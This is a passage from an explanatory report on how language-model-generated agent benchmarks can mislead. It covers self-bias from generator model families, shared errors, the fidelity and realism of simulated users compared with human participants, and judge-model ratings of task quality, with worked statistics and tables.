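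Slightly ambiguous wording in a request could help agents that resemble the model that wrote it. For example, TRAJECT-Bench includes a request for hotels with a "good record". The model that wrote this request, or a closely related model, is probably more likely than other agents to take the phrase to mean a high review score.

The verifier can bias a benchmark away from hard tasks, because it discards tasks it fails to solve. The generator has less need to avoid hard tasks when it starts from a known solution sequence, because describing a problem whose solution is given is easier than solving it. This may be one reason why Gemini-3-Flash could write the base tasks for τᶜ-Bench and still lose more points there than most other agents. It isn't clear in advance whether self-bias in agent benchmarks is positive or negative, so builders have to measure it.

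### Separating a family advantage from ability and difficulty

The simplest test is whether models from the generator's family outscore others on its benchmark, but they may do so because they are more capable overall. In *MultivationBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about people's motives, models from the generators' families scored 5.9 points higher than the rest. Their lead was not reliably larger on the part that models had written, so they were probably just stronger models.

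Comparing an agent's score on its own family's tasks with its score on other tasks has a different flaw, because one family may write easier tasks. To rule out both problems, every generator should write tasks for the same tools and tool sequences, and every agent should attempt every task. The following invented example has two generators, A and B, agents A and B from their respective families, and an agent C unrelated to either.

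| Agent | Tasks by generator A | Tasks by generator B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 55% |
| B | 60% | 53% |
| C | 58% | 51% |

Agent A scores 15 points higher on its own family's tasks than on those from agent B's family. Agent C also scores 7 points higher on the tasks from A's family, so those tasks are easier, and A's family advantage is the remaining 8 points. Agent B scores 7 points lower on its own family's tasks, which the difference in difficulty explains, so it has no family advantage. Without agent C's scores, we couldn't tell whether A or B benefits from its own family's tasks.

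With more generators and agents, a statistical model can make the same comparison for all of them at once. If p is the probability that an agent passes a task, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the agent − difficulty of the task + β × S

where S is 1 if the agent and the generator belong to the same family and 0 otherwise. A positive β is a family advantage. Without the last term, this is the Rasch model, which psychologists use to separate the ability of test-takers from the difficulty of questions. *MathDuels* (2026) applies the Rasch model to mathematics problems that models write for each other, and leaves out each model's attempts at its own problems. This is a good way to protect a ranking from direct self-bias, but it doesn't measure the bias, and it keeps the attempts of closely related models.

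The design needs many tasks. If pass rates are near 50% and the agents' results are moderately correlated, the 8-point advantage in the example would have a standard error of about 8 points with 100 tasks per generator and about 4 points with 400. Testing several agents from each family would also help.

In an agent benchmark, a model may also verify the tasks, make them harder, play the user or judge the result. A builder who changes only the generator will miss any advantage from these other roles, so each role needs either its own term in the formula or a model from outside all the tested families. Having people correct the answer keys for a random half of the tasks would also show how much of β comes from wrong keys.

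*DevBench* (2026) used nearly this design for programming tasks. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote 684 candidate tasks, and the effect of being from the same family as the task's writer was small and not statistically significant. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) had models from four families write tasks in which a model must find the part of a text that doesn't fit. It also found almost no same-family advantage, and no family came first on its own tasks. The large self-bias that Yuan and colleagues found is therefore not universal. *DevBench* may differ from their result because it checks code by running it, and running the recorded calls should help agent benchmarks in the same way.

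### Direct tests with tool-using agents

Three recent studies test for a family advantage in agents that use tools. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) comes closest to the full design. Qwen3.6-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.1-Pro each generated 560 questions, and every agent answered all of them by searching a retailer's data. After accounting for each question's difficulty and each agent's ability, the study found no significant advantage for any family.

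Gemma, which is made by Google like Gemini, scored 53.6% on Gemini's questions and 47.9% on average on the others, a gap of 5.7 points. The average agent also scored 2.7 points higher on Gemini's questions, and adjusting for this leaves 3 points for a possible family advantage. The agents only had to find information, so the study doesn't cover tasks like Dana's, where an agent has to change something and follow a policy.

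*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 agents on 750 tasks written by several model families. To create each task, one model pursues a goal on live servers, and a model from another family turns the recorded run into a task. A program scores the agents by whether they produce the required effects. The 17 agents whose families wrote some of the tasks had an average advantage of 0.5 points on their own family's tasks.

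The gap varies widely between models. GLM-5.1 passed 71.9% of the tasks its own family wrote and 46.4% of the others, a gap of 25.5 points. The gap was 28.2 points for GPT-5.4-mini, −19.0 for MiniMax-M3 and −18.5 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The overall scores imply that GLM's family wrote about 115 of the tasks, GPT's about 45, and the other two between 25 and 30 each. The two positive gaps are about five and four standard errors from zero, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The negative gaps are only a little over two standard errors from zero.

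But these gaps aren't adjusted for task difficulty. Agents passed 39% of tasks with short tool chains and 13% of those with long ones, so a model family that happened to write many tasks with short chains would seem to favour its own agents. If all agents scored unusually high on GLM's tasks, adjusting for this would remove most of GLM-5.1's gap. Kamiński and colleagues don't report those scores, and they haven't had different families write tasks from the same recorded runs.

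Excluding tasks written by an agent's own model family from its score barely changed the ranking. GLM-5.1 fell from second to third place, and its score fell from 50.3% to 46.4%. The change was small because no family wrote more than 18% of the full set of tasks from which the benchmark's 750 came. If GLM's family had written the whole benchmark, a real advantage of 25 points on its own tasks would have raised GLM-5.1's score by 25 points.

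*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that work with images, and Gemini-3.1-Pro generated all its tasks. The researchers then had GPT-5.4 write new versions from the same outlines and gave four agents 100 tasks from each model. The GPT-5.4 agent scored 39% on Gemini's versions and 31% on GPT-5.4's. The other three agents scored an average of 6 points lower on GPT-5.4's versions, so GPT-5.4 had no visible advantage on the tasks it wrote.

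This test provides only weak evidence. None of the four agents was a Gemini model, so the test couldn't show whether the released benchmark favours Gemini. Both versions used Gemini's outlines, which mostly excluded differences in the situations each model would choose. Humans reviewed the released tasks but not GPT-5.4's versions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.80, but with four agents, one in six random orderings would agree at least that well.

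Ma and colleagues found clearer evidence of a family effect in judging. When they replaced a Gemini judge with a Qwen judge, the scores of Qwen agents rose by 6.8 points on average and those of other agents by 1.3. Both judges scored the same recorded runs, so neither task difficulty nor the agents' ability can explain the difference. As with translation, the choice of judge seems to matter more than the choice of generator, which is a good reason to score agents with a program where possible.

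These results suggest that agents don't usually have a large family advantage. They don't rule out advantages of a few points, or a large one for a particular model. A builder who publishes a leaderboard shouldn't rely on the average of +0.5, because readers usually want to know whether a specific agent's score is inflated.

### Relatives from other companies

Agents can be related without having the same developer. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often if they have the same basic architecture. On one leaderboard, sharing an architecture raised this agreement by 7.6 percentage points, compared with 6.6 points for sharing a developer.

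Training data can also make models alike. Pipelines such as *Agent-World* and *EnvFactory* use language models to write tasks for training agents. An agent trained on thousands of tasks from one generator has probably learned how that generator phrases requests and which details it tends to overlook. This could give the agent an advantage on a benchmark written by the same generator, even if a different company built the agent. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for agents, but it is plausible enough that such agents shouldn't be treated as unrelated to the generator.

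If agents related to the generator also gain from its benchmark, including them in the comparison group hides part of the bias. Suppose the generator gains 7 points on its own benchmark and agents trained on its data gain 4. If half of the comparison agents were trained on its data, the group gains 2 points on average and the generator's advantage appears to be only 5. *DynamicMCPBench* counts Hammer 2.1 as an agent whose family wrote none of the tasks, although Hammer 2.1 is based on a Qwen model and Qwen wrote some of the tasks.

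A separate term for agents trained on the generator's output would solve this if builders knew which agents those were. Developers often don't publish their training data, and *DevBench* notes that modern programming models share much of their training data anyway. Builders can at least record which base model and published training sets an agent uses, and treat the rest as unknown.

### Mixing generators

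Yuan and colleagues reduce self-bias by having several generators work together. They apply three remedies to the individual questions:

1. Each generator lists attributes that questions can have, such as topic or number of reasoning steps. The generators merge these lists, so that none of them draws only on its own ideas.
2. A randomly chosen generator rewords each question, which mixes the styles.
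3. All generators answer every question, and the author compares their reasoning before it settles on the final label.

The method then combines the benchmarks, giving some more weight than others. Builders usually have no human-written benchmark to measure self-bias against, so the method uses agreement with the other benchmarks as a substitute. It starts with equal weights and calculates every model's score on the combined benchmark. It then sets each benchmark's new weight in proportion to the correlation between its scores and the combined scores, or close to zero if the correlation is negative. It repeats these steps until the weights stop changing.

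Across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. The correlation with scores on human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The steps for one of the two methods in mathematics show what made the difference:

| Version | Self-bias | Correlation with human-written benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 0.121 | 0.786 |
| With the three remedies for questions | 0.100 | 0.837 |
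| With equal shares from several generators | 0.022 | 0.922 |
| With weighted shares | 0.014 | 0.939 |

Most of the improvement came from mixing the benchmarks. If five generators each write a fifth of the questions, each has its own advantage on only a fifth of the test. Reviewing the labels helped less than one would expect if wrong labels cause most of the bias. Review alone lowered self-bias in mathematics from 0.121 to 0.111. It raised the share of correct labels, as judged by o3-mini, only from 87.7% to 89.2%, so most of the wrong labels apparently remained.

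A builder of agent benchmarks could use the same ideas. Several models could propose situations for the shop, one could write Dana's message from another's scenario, and agents from different families could attempt the task, with a person reviewing any disagreement. The builder would need to check the rewording, because a model can drop a requirement while changing the style. Yuan and colleagues report that their method uses about 30% more tokens, which is a modest increase for short questions, but running several agents on every long task could add many more.

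The weighting gives less weight to a benchmark that disagrees with the others, even if it disagrees because its author was the only one to read a rule correctly. Giving each benchmark an equal share avoids this problem and keeps most of the benefit.

### Errors that the generators share

Mixing generators works when they make different mistakes. Suppose seven models would each write a wrong answer key for 10% of tasks. They all misread the same rule on 4% of tasks and err independently on the rest. A majority vote among the seven lowers the error rate to just over 4%, but a vote among 700 such models would still leave 4%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves more generally that if the errors of all models are equally and positively correlated, the error rate stays above zero however many models vote, even if their answers are combined in the best possible way.

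Real models share many errors. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (random guessing would give 33%) and 42% of the time on another (13% for guessing). In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%.

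Some of these shared errors could be correct answers that a faulty answer key marks wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked this for questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. Possible mistakes in the key affected 5.5% of the questions, and removing those questions barely changed the models' shared error, so most of it came from the models or the questions.

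Self-bias compares a model with other models, so it can't reveal an error they all share. If every generator overlooks the shop's cancellation fee, every answer key will list a $39 refund, and every agent that overlooks the fee will pass. Measured self-bias will be zero, even though a human clerk who deducts the fee would fail. The correlation with human-written benchmarks may not reveal the error either, because adding the same number of points to every agent's score doesn't change the correlation.

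This makes the reassuring results about model families harder to interpret. A same-family term near zero could mean that generators favour no family's agents, or that they favour all families' agents about equally. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives some support to the second possibility. When leading models judged which of two answers was better, the errors of models from different companies correlated at 0.42, about the same as the errors of two Gemini models (0.40). The study of numerical estimates also found no clear sign that models from the same family share more errors than others. Kim and colleagues found such a difference, but it was small compared with the agreement among models in general. They also found that more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even across companies.

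A verifier from another company may therefore be less independent than it seems. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of a leading model and those of a weaker open-weight model, so a weaker model may be a useful second checker even though it makes more mistakes. It can flag tasks on which the stronger models may have made the same mistake, but a person still has to decide which answer is right. In the shop example, that person would read the refund policy and work out Dana's refund before seeing the recorded answer.

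## When a language model also plays the user

In a conversational benchmark, the simulated user writes the customer's messages as the test runs, so nobody can fully check the request beforehand. If the simulated user omits or invents a detail, the agent's score can change even when the task and the answer key are sound.

### Hidden instructions and sampled messages

In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), each task has an instruction that only the simulated user receives. It states who the customer is, what they want and what they would accept instead. In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If only one of these is possible, they prefer whichever saves the most money. An instruction for the shop might read: "You are Dana, dana@example.com. You no longer want the kettle you ordered, and you want your money back."

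The model playing Dana writes an opening message. After each reply from the agent, the model receives the instruction and the conversation so far and writes the next message. It never sees the agent's tool calls. According to *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), the τ-bench user has to reveal information gradually, invent nothing and stop only when the goal is met. The simulated user ends the conversation with a stop marker, and a program then checks the database.

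The messages are sampled, so they differ from run to run. Dana may mention the money at once, only when asked, or never, so the same agent can pass one run and fail the next.

Yao and colleagues use this variation to test reliability. Their measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent passes all k runs of the same task. If c of n runs succeed, the estimate for one task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes. GPT-4o passed about 61% of retail tasks on a single run, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

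Errors by the simulated user can lower an agent's pass^8. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the simulated user in the retail tasks had an error rate of 40% and a critical error rate of 12%. If critical errors occurred at random and always made the agent fail, a perfect agent would have a pass^8 of 0.88⁸, or about 36%. Errors probably concentrate on certain tasks, which would make the effect smaller, but pass^8 still counts failures caused by the simulated user against the agent.

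Yao and colleagues tried to prevent ambiguity by running an agent on each task, reading the conversation and rewriting the instruction until only one outcome seemed possible. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and examined those with low success rates. Repeated runs help because a missing detail, such as the payment method, causes a failure only when the simulated user's choice differs from the expected one. A pipeline that accepts a generated task after one successful attempt can easily miss such omissions.

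### When the simulated user breaks its instructions

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested seven models as simulated users on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, always with GPT-5.5 as the agent. Claude Opus 4.8 turned each task's user instructions into four to eight criteria and graded the conversations. A model's fidelity score is the share of its conversations in which it met every applicable criterion. Scores ranged from 60% for GPT-5.4-mini to 86% for Gemini-3.5-Flash.

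In the most common failure, with 480 cases, the simulated user gave information before the agent asked for it. One simulated customer opened a telecom conversation with his name and phone number. In another 134 cases, the user departed from the goal, for example by stopping early or accepting an outcome that the instructions ruled out. Other simulated users withheld information or made unfounded claims. One said it was turning off airplane mode but made no tool call, so the phone stayed in airplane mode.

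The agent's pass rate fell by 52 percentage points on average when the simulated user departed from its goal, but by only 4 when the user disclosed information too early, which was the most common failure. A final-state check therefore barely detects early disclosure, even though it changes what the agent has to do. In successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call when the user disclosed too much, much as it would if a written request gave away its steps.

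Overall, 24.4% of the agent's successful conversations contained a violation by the user. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on which model played the user. Each task was run once with each user model, so each average has a standard error of about 2 points, which is too small to explain most of that range.

The violation rates depend on Claude's grading, and Claude overlooked some violations. In telecom, a program could check whether the simulated user had taken the actions the task required. It found 54 conversations with a missed action, and Claude had passed the user on every criterion in 23 of them.

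### Replacing the simulated user with people

A simulated user can follow every instruction and still not behave like a customer. Two studies tested this by having people play the customer in τ-bench, with the same tasks and agent.

The larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), recruited 451 people in the US to play the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They covered each task three times, and 31 models played the same customers. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, and as high as 77.8% with one of them.

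The simulated users were wordier and more polite. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1.0% had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. Markers of politeness appeared in 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 15.3% of people's. In one return, a participant identified himself with a name and postcode and took eight turns to finish, while GPT-4o wrote full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number and finished in three turns. When the agent opened the wrong flight reservation in another task, a participant bluntly repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested what to do next.

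*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria, who each completed 4 of 18 retail tasks. Most groups had about 40 people. GPT-4o was both the agent and the simulated user. The tasks included three from each of six difficulty levels, defined by how many of five simulated runs succeeded, so the agent's average success rate with simulated users was 50%. With US participants it was 45.2%.

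This small difference hides larger ones in opposite directions. Both studies measure them with a calibration error:

Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ and sᵢ are the agent's success rates with people and with simulated users on tasks of difficulty level i, and wᵢ is that level's share of the data. The error for US participants was 15.1 points. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it always failed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

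Some of the gap on the hardest tasks may come from how Seshadri and colleagues selected them. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing all five runs, so the agent would probably have solved some of these tasks in further runs with the same simulated user. Selection is less likely to explain the drop from 60% to 39%, because luck in the selection would tend to move a rerun towards the agent's average over all 115 retail tasks, which was 68%. But each level contains only three tasks, so one unusual task could have a large effect.

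The agent did much worse with some groups than with others:

| Participants | Age | Success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, Standard American English | 55+ | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 55+ | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
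| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference between the two US dialect groups remained significant after adjusting for age, education and experience with AI, while the differences between countries were not significant. The study recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so it can't separate dialect from other differences between these groups. The oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 people. Still, the simulated average of 50% nearly matches the 50.6% for all speakers of Standard American English and is almost 11 points above the 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a shop that saw only the simulated score wouldn't learn that its agent serves some customers worse.

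### What the human participants can't show

The participants were playing a role, which probably caused some failures that real customers wouldn't have. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with human users and 45 with simulated users. The user alone was at fault in 62.2% of the human conversations and 40.0% of the simulated ones. The agent alone was at fault in 24.5% and 48.9%, respectively. A participant playing Dana can forget to ask for a refund because the $39 isn't hers, whereas the real Dana would probably notice and write again. Zhou, Sun and colleagues used a GPT-5 judge to remove conversations with poor role-playing, which should reduce this problem but may also have removed some ordinary human sloppiness.

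People's verdicts don't settle the matter either. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, participants judged that 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check were successful, and that a third of those that passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful. Participants can't see the database, so they may be pleased with an agent that made a mistake. Some of τ-bench's answer keys are also faulty. *GAUGE* (2026) likewise found that satisfaction with a conversation was unrelated to task success. But when it ranked 25 agents by a model judge's average ratings, the ranking closely matched the one by task success (a correlation of 0.94).

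### Compliance and realism can conflict

Jain and Sandhu measure whether a simulated user follows its instructions, while the human studies measure whether it behaves like a person. A simulated customer who opens with a name and phone number violates the instruction to wait, but many real customers would begin that way. People also made more of the mistakes that led to failed tasks, so a model trained to copy people closely might well get a lower fidelity score.

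Which standard matters more depends on what the builder wants to conclude. If the builder wants to know whether an agent can ask for missing information, the simulated user has to withhold it reliably. The user should disclose as much as the shop's customers do if the goal is to estimate how well the agent would serve them. Compliance matters a great deal for the harder tasks in τᶜ-Bench, where the user has to make false claims and resist correction, because a simulated user that fails to do so makes the task easier.

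A simulated user can behave realistically and still produce unrealistic scores. Zhou, Sun and colleagues combine behaviour, calibration and agreement with people's ratings into an index from 0 to 100. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index among the models, 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. Claude-3.7-Sonnet scored 60.3, but its calibration error was 8.1 points, the same as between separate groups of people and lower than DeepSeek-V3.1's 11.9. With 31 models tested, that low error could be partly luck. Even so, a builder who only needs accurate success rates should measure calibration directly rather than choose the model that sounds most human.

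### Changing the user can reverse a ranking

In the generated airline tasks of τᶜ-Bench, the better agent depends on who plays the customer, as results from Keren and colleagues show:

| Simulated user | GPT-5.2 as agent | Gemini-3-Flash as agent | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.49 | 0.34 | GPT-5.2 by 15 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.34 | 0.56 | Gemini-3-Flash by 22 points |

With 50 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 7 points. If we treat the scores as independent, each gap has a standard error of nearly 10 points, so the first gap is about 1.5 standard errors from zero and the second about 2.3. The total swing of 37 points has a standard error of about 14, so it is 2.7 standard errors from zero.

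These errors apply to conclusions about airline tasks in general. The results are more certain for these 50 tasks alone. Keren and colleagues also report pass^3, which requires at least three runs per task, and with three runs random variation adds at most about 6 points of error to each gap. The reversal on these tasks is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it might not recur on new airline tasks.

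Each agent did better here with the other company's model as the user, the opposite of what one would expect if models worked best with others from the same company. This pattern doesn't hold throughout the benchmark, since GPT-5.2 did slightly better with itself as the user on the generated retail and telecom tasks. Across the five agents tested with both users, scores were higher with GPT-5.2 as the user in 11 of 15 cases, so it seems to be the easier user in general.

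Changing the user model reversed the order of these two agents on the human-written retail tasks, but not on the generated retail or telecom tasks. On the human-written tasks, GPT-5.2 led by 4 points when Gemini-3-Flash played the user and trailed by 18 when GPT-5.2 played the user. The problem therefore isn't specific to generated tasks.

Other evidence suggests that the choice of simulated user affects scores more than rankings. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training an open model, tested four agents on τ²-Bench with three simulated users. One agent's retail score was 57.0% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the user and 80.7% with Sonnet 5. In telecom, the four agents ranked in the same order with all three users. The same agent also came first in retail with every user, although its lead shrank to 0.2 points with Sonnet 5.

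Agents scored highest with Sonnet 5 as the user in all 12 combinations of agent and domain. Seshadri and colleagues also got a higher score with Sonnet 4.5 as the user (75.9%) than with Sonnet 3.7 (67.0%). If newer models tend to make tasks easier when they play the user, updating a benchmark's simulated user will raise scores even when the agents haven't improved. Benchmark builders should report the exact user model with every score and rerun older agents when they change it.

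### How to judge a simulated user

Measures of a simulator's quality can miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) replayed real sessions in which people worked with agents on websites, designs and documents, then planted ten faults in the simulated user. For instance, they gave it another goal, removed its requirements, made it stop early or told it to favour one agent. Three earlier sets of measures detected only five or six of the ten faults, and none detected the favouritism. On these measures, simulated users even got better combined scores when they were told to approve broken work.

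Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose judging simulators at three levels:

- *Ranking of agents*: do the simulated users rank agents as real users do?
- *Behaviour of the whole group*: do simulated users as a group ask, correct and approve as often as real ones?
- *Individual conversations*: does each simulated user keep the goal, requirements and manner of the person it represents?

A group of simulated users can look realistic even when its members pursue the wrong goals. In one replay, the simulated user asked for a video channel about internet mysteries, although the original user had wanted one about alternate history. The replay still scored full marks on two earlier measures. Even if each conversation is faithful, the resulting ranking of agents may not be fair. One simulated user asked for a logo and banner and called the result "perfect" both when one agent delivered the images and when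 another delivered only prompts for making them.

The new measures detected all ten faults, but the test was lenient because a fault counted as detected if any one measure reacted to it. The measures were much worse at separating individual faulty conversations from unaltered ones. With a threshold that let through 5% of the faulty conversations, the best measure kept only 10% of the unaltered simulated ones. A builder can use the measures to learn that a simulator has a problem, but not to reliably filter out the faulty conversations.

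None of six simulators scored best at all three levels on 351 real sessions. The simulator from SimulatorArena, an earlier project, came closest to real users' ranking of nine agents, with a rank correlation of 0.67. A simulator by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues had the best overall score but a rank correlation of only 0.44. For a leaderboard, the first level matters most, and the other two help to explain a poor result. A final-state check also offers some protection because a program decides whether the task succeeded, but it can't correct for a simulated user that changes the goal or leaves early.

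### The case for simulation and the remedies

Simulated users are cheap. By Jain and Sandhu's figures, the open model Gemma-31B costs about 1.75 cents per conversation, so one run of all 375 tasks costs under $7. People needed roughly nine or ten minutes per task in the study by Seshadri and colleagues. At that pace, the same run would take more than 50 hours. A simulated user can also repeat a task many times for every new agent. Builders can also test how an unfinished agent handles angry or dishonest customers without exposing real customers to its mistakes.

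Giving the simulated user tools is one promising way to reduce its errors. In the telecom tasks of τ²-Bench, the simulated customer operates a simulated phone, so a program determines what the status bar shows. Barres and colleagues report an error rate of 16% for this user and a critical error rate of 6%, both about half the corresponding rates in the retail tasks or less. Tools help when the user has to fix a phone, but they help little when the user only has to say what they want.

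Prompting simulated users to behave more like humans has had mixed results. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to vary its tone, reveal information gradually and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but its calibration error on 50 tasks rose from 18 to 29 points. Seshadri and colleagues told their simulated user to be less polite, which improved calibration for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian and Kenyan participants but worsened it for the other two groups. After this change, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to another difficulty level, but with only five runs per task, seven or eight would be expected to move by chance.

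Another approach is to train models specifically to act as users. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) cites work in which such models substantially lowered assistants' apparent performance. Lower scores alone don't show that the simulated users are realistic, because a confused user also lowers scores. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested four specialised models, and agents did worse with all of them than with people. The researchers blame the models' poor grasp of complex instructions. One model sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. A newer trained model, from *MIMESIS* (2026), came last overall in the comparison of six simulators.

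Using several models as simulated users shows whether a result depends on one of them, as it does in the τᶜ-Bench airline tasks. Like mixing generators, this can't remove a bias the models share, such as being more cooperative than real customers.

Only a comparison with people can measure that bias. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), for example, tests its calibrated simulators against 483 human conversations on τ²-Bench tasks. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend running the whole benchmark with simulated users and having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and difficulty level. They also advise testing a simulator on human conversations that were not used to improve it.

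A builder could use the smaller set to correct the overall score:

corrected score = simulated score on all tasks + (human score − simulated score on the smaller set)

Suppose an agent scores 78% with simulated users on 400 tasks. On 100 of those tasks, it scores 76% with simulated users and 64% with people. The corrected score is 78 + (64 − 76) = 66%. With 100 tasks, the correction has a standard error of roughly 5 points, so it can remove a large bias but can't reliably rank agents with similar scores. Each agent needs its own correction, since subtracting the same 12 points from every score would leave the ranking unchanged.

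## Whether scores agree with human-written tasks and real use

A benchmark can have correct answer keys, no measurable self-bias and a well-behaved simulated user, and still poorly predict how agents perform elsewhere. Checking this requires a comparison with evidence from outside the pipeline that generated the benchmark. Researchers have used ratings of task quality, rankings on human-written tasks, the effects of training on generated tasks, and user satisfaction when people use agents for their own work. Quality ratings are the easiest to collect and the weakest evidence, because no agent has to attempt a task.

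### Quality ratings by models

Koren and colleagues used the IntellAgent pipeline to generate benchmarks with five models: GPT-5.4, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and Llama models with 70, 8 and 1 billion parameters. Each model wrote 100 airline tasks and 95 retail tasks. The answer key of each task is a written account of the expected behaviour. Three judge models scored the benchmarks on four metrics:

- *Description alignment* rates from 1 to 10 how well the expected behaviour fits the customer's request.
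- *Policy alignment* rates from 1 to 10 how well the expected behaviour follows the company's policy.
- *Violations per task* is the average number of policy rules that the customer's request would break. Asking to remove a passenger from a booking counts as one if the policy forbids changing the number of passengers.
- *Violation coverage* is the share of policy rules that the requests in at least three tasks would break.

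The last two metrics exclude requests that the policy allows. Koren and colleagues explain that nearly every task touches on most of the rules, so counting relevant rules would give almost any benchmark full coverage.

The metrics were tested on the assumption that stronger models write better benchmarks. GPT-5.4 and Claude formed the top tier, the two larger Llama models the middle, and the smallest Llama the bottom. This gives eight pairs in which one benchmark should be better than the other, and the ordering score is the share of those pairs that come out as expected. On the airline benchmarks, every metric scored 1.0 with every judge. On the retail benchmarks, the average was 0.92 and the lowest individual scores were 0.75, or six of the eight pairs.

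A metric that ranked the five benchmarks at random would get all eight pairs right only one time in 30, so the metrics clearly detect some difference between the benchmarks. But the test mostly measures whether they can distinguish a leading model's work from a much smaller model's. It doesn't compare GPT-5.4 with Claude because both are in the same tier, though a builder is more likely to be choosing between those two.

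Koren and colleagues also damaged the benchmarks on purpose. Description alignment fell steadily as they swapped the expected behaviours of 20% to 80% of the tasks, and the policy metrics fell when they judged airline tasks by the retail policy and vice versa. These faults are crude, so a judge that detects them may still miss a subtler one, such as a refund that is $5 too high.

One of the researchers then rated 50 tasks by the same criteria the judges used. The table gives the correlation (Kendall's τ_b) between the human ratings and each judge's scores.

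| Metric | Claude-4.5-Sonnet | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-2-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description alignment | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Policy alignment | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Violations per task | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

If there are no ties, a value of 0.32 means the judge and the human put 66% of task pairs in the same order, and 0.67 means about 84%, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges agree with the human most when they count violations and less when they assess the answer key, although the answer key matters more for whether agents get the right score.

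The correlations pool the 50 tasks from all five generators. If the human and the judge both rate the smallest Llama model's tasks poorly, that alone produces a positive correlation, even if they disagree about which of GPT-5.4's tasks are faulty. Separate correlations for each generator would show whether the judges can find the bad tasks in a good benchmark. A second annotator from outside the research team would also help.

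### Do stronger models write better benchmarks?

Koren and colleagues conclude that their results support their starting assumption. The ordering scores can't support it alone, because the test is built on that assumption. The human ratings could, but the researchers report only the correlations, not the average rating for each generator.

The metrics also partly reward difficulty. The strongest generators wrote airline tasks with 1.5 to 2.3 violations each, which makes the tasks harder but makes them better only if the builder wants to test refusals that often. GPT-4o carried out the final stages of every benchmark because weaker models couldn't complete them reliably, so the comparison covers only the earlier stages.

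A stronger model still plausibly misreads fewer rules and therefore writes fewer wrong answer keys, but that would not show that its benchmark better predicts how agents do elsewhere. A builder could test this by running the same agents on all five benchmarks and on human-written tasks, but Koren and colleagues designed their method to work without running any agents.

### Five faults in the expected behaviour

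The ratings are more useful for finding specific faults. Koren and colleagues read airline tasks with low policy scores, along with the judge's reasons, and found five recurring problems in the expected behaviour:

- It contains invented steps or actions that the policy doesn't support.
- It leaves out information that the agent has to collect.
- It leaves out the customer's explicit confirmation before a change.
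- It handles compensation incorrectly.
- It includes something the policy forbids.

In one task, a customer with an existing booking asks about refunds in case of illness. The expected behaviour is for the agent to offer travel insurance, but the policy allows insurance only at the time of booking, so an agent that follows the policy departs from the expected behaviour. Levi and Kadar write that IntellAgent's simulated user sees the expected behaviour and can end the conversation when the agent departs from it. A critic then checks the user's reason against the company's instructions and may catch the error. But in their experiments GPT-4o generated the tasks, played the user and acted as the critic, so as critic it may well have repeated the mistake it made when generating the task.

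The judge gave the insurance task 6 out of 10, although its instructions call for 1 to 3 when the answer key includes disallowed actions. In another task, it lowered the policy score because the customer's description didn't mention the price of insurance or the limits on payment methods, which belong in the policy. A builder should therefore read the judge's reasons rather than only filter by score. The list of faults doesn't show how common each one is, because the researchers looked only at low-scoring tasks.

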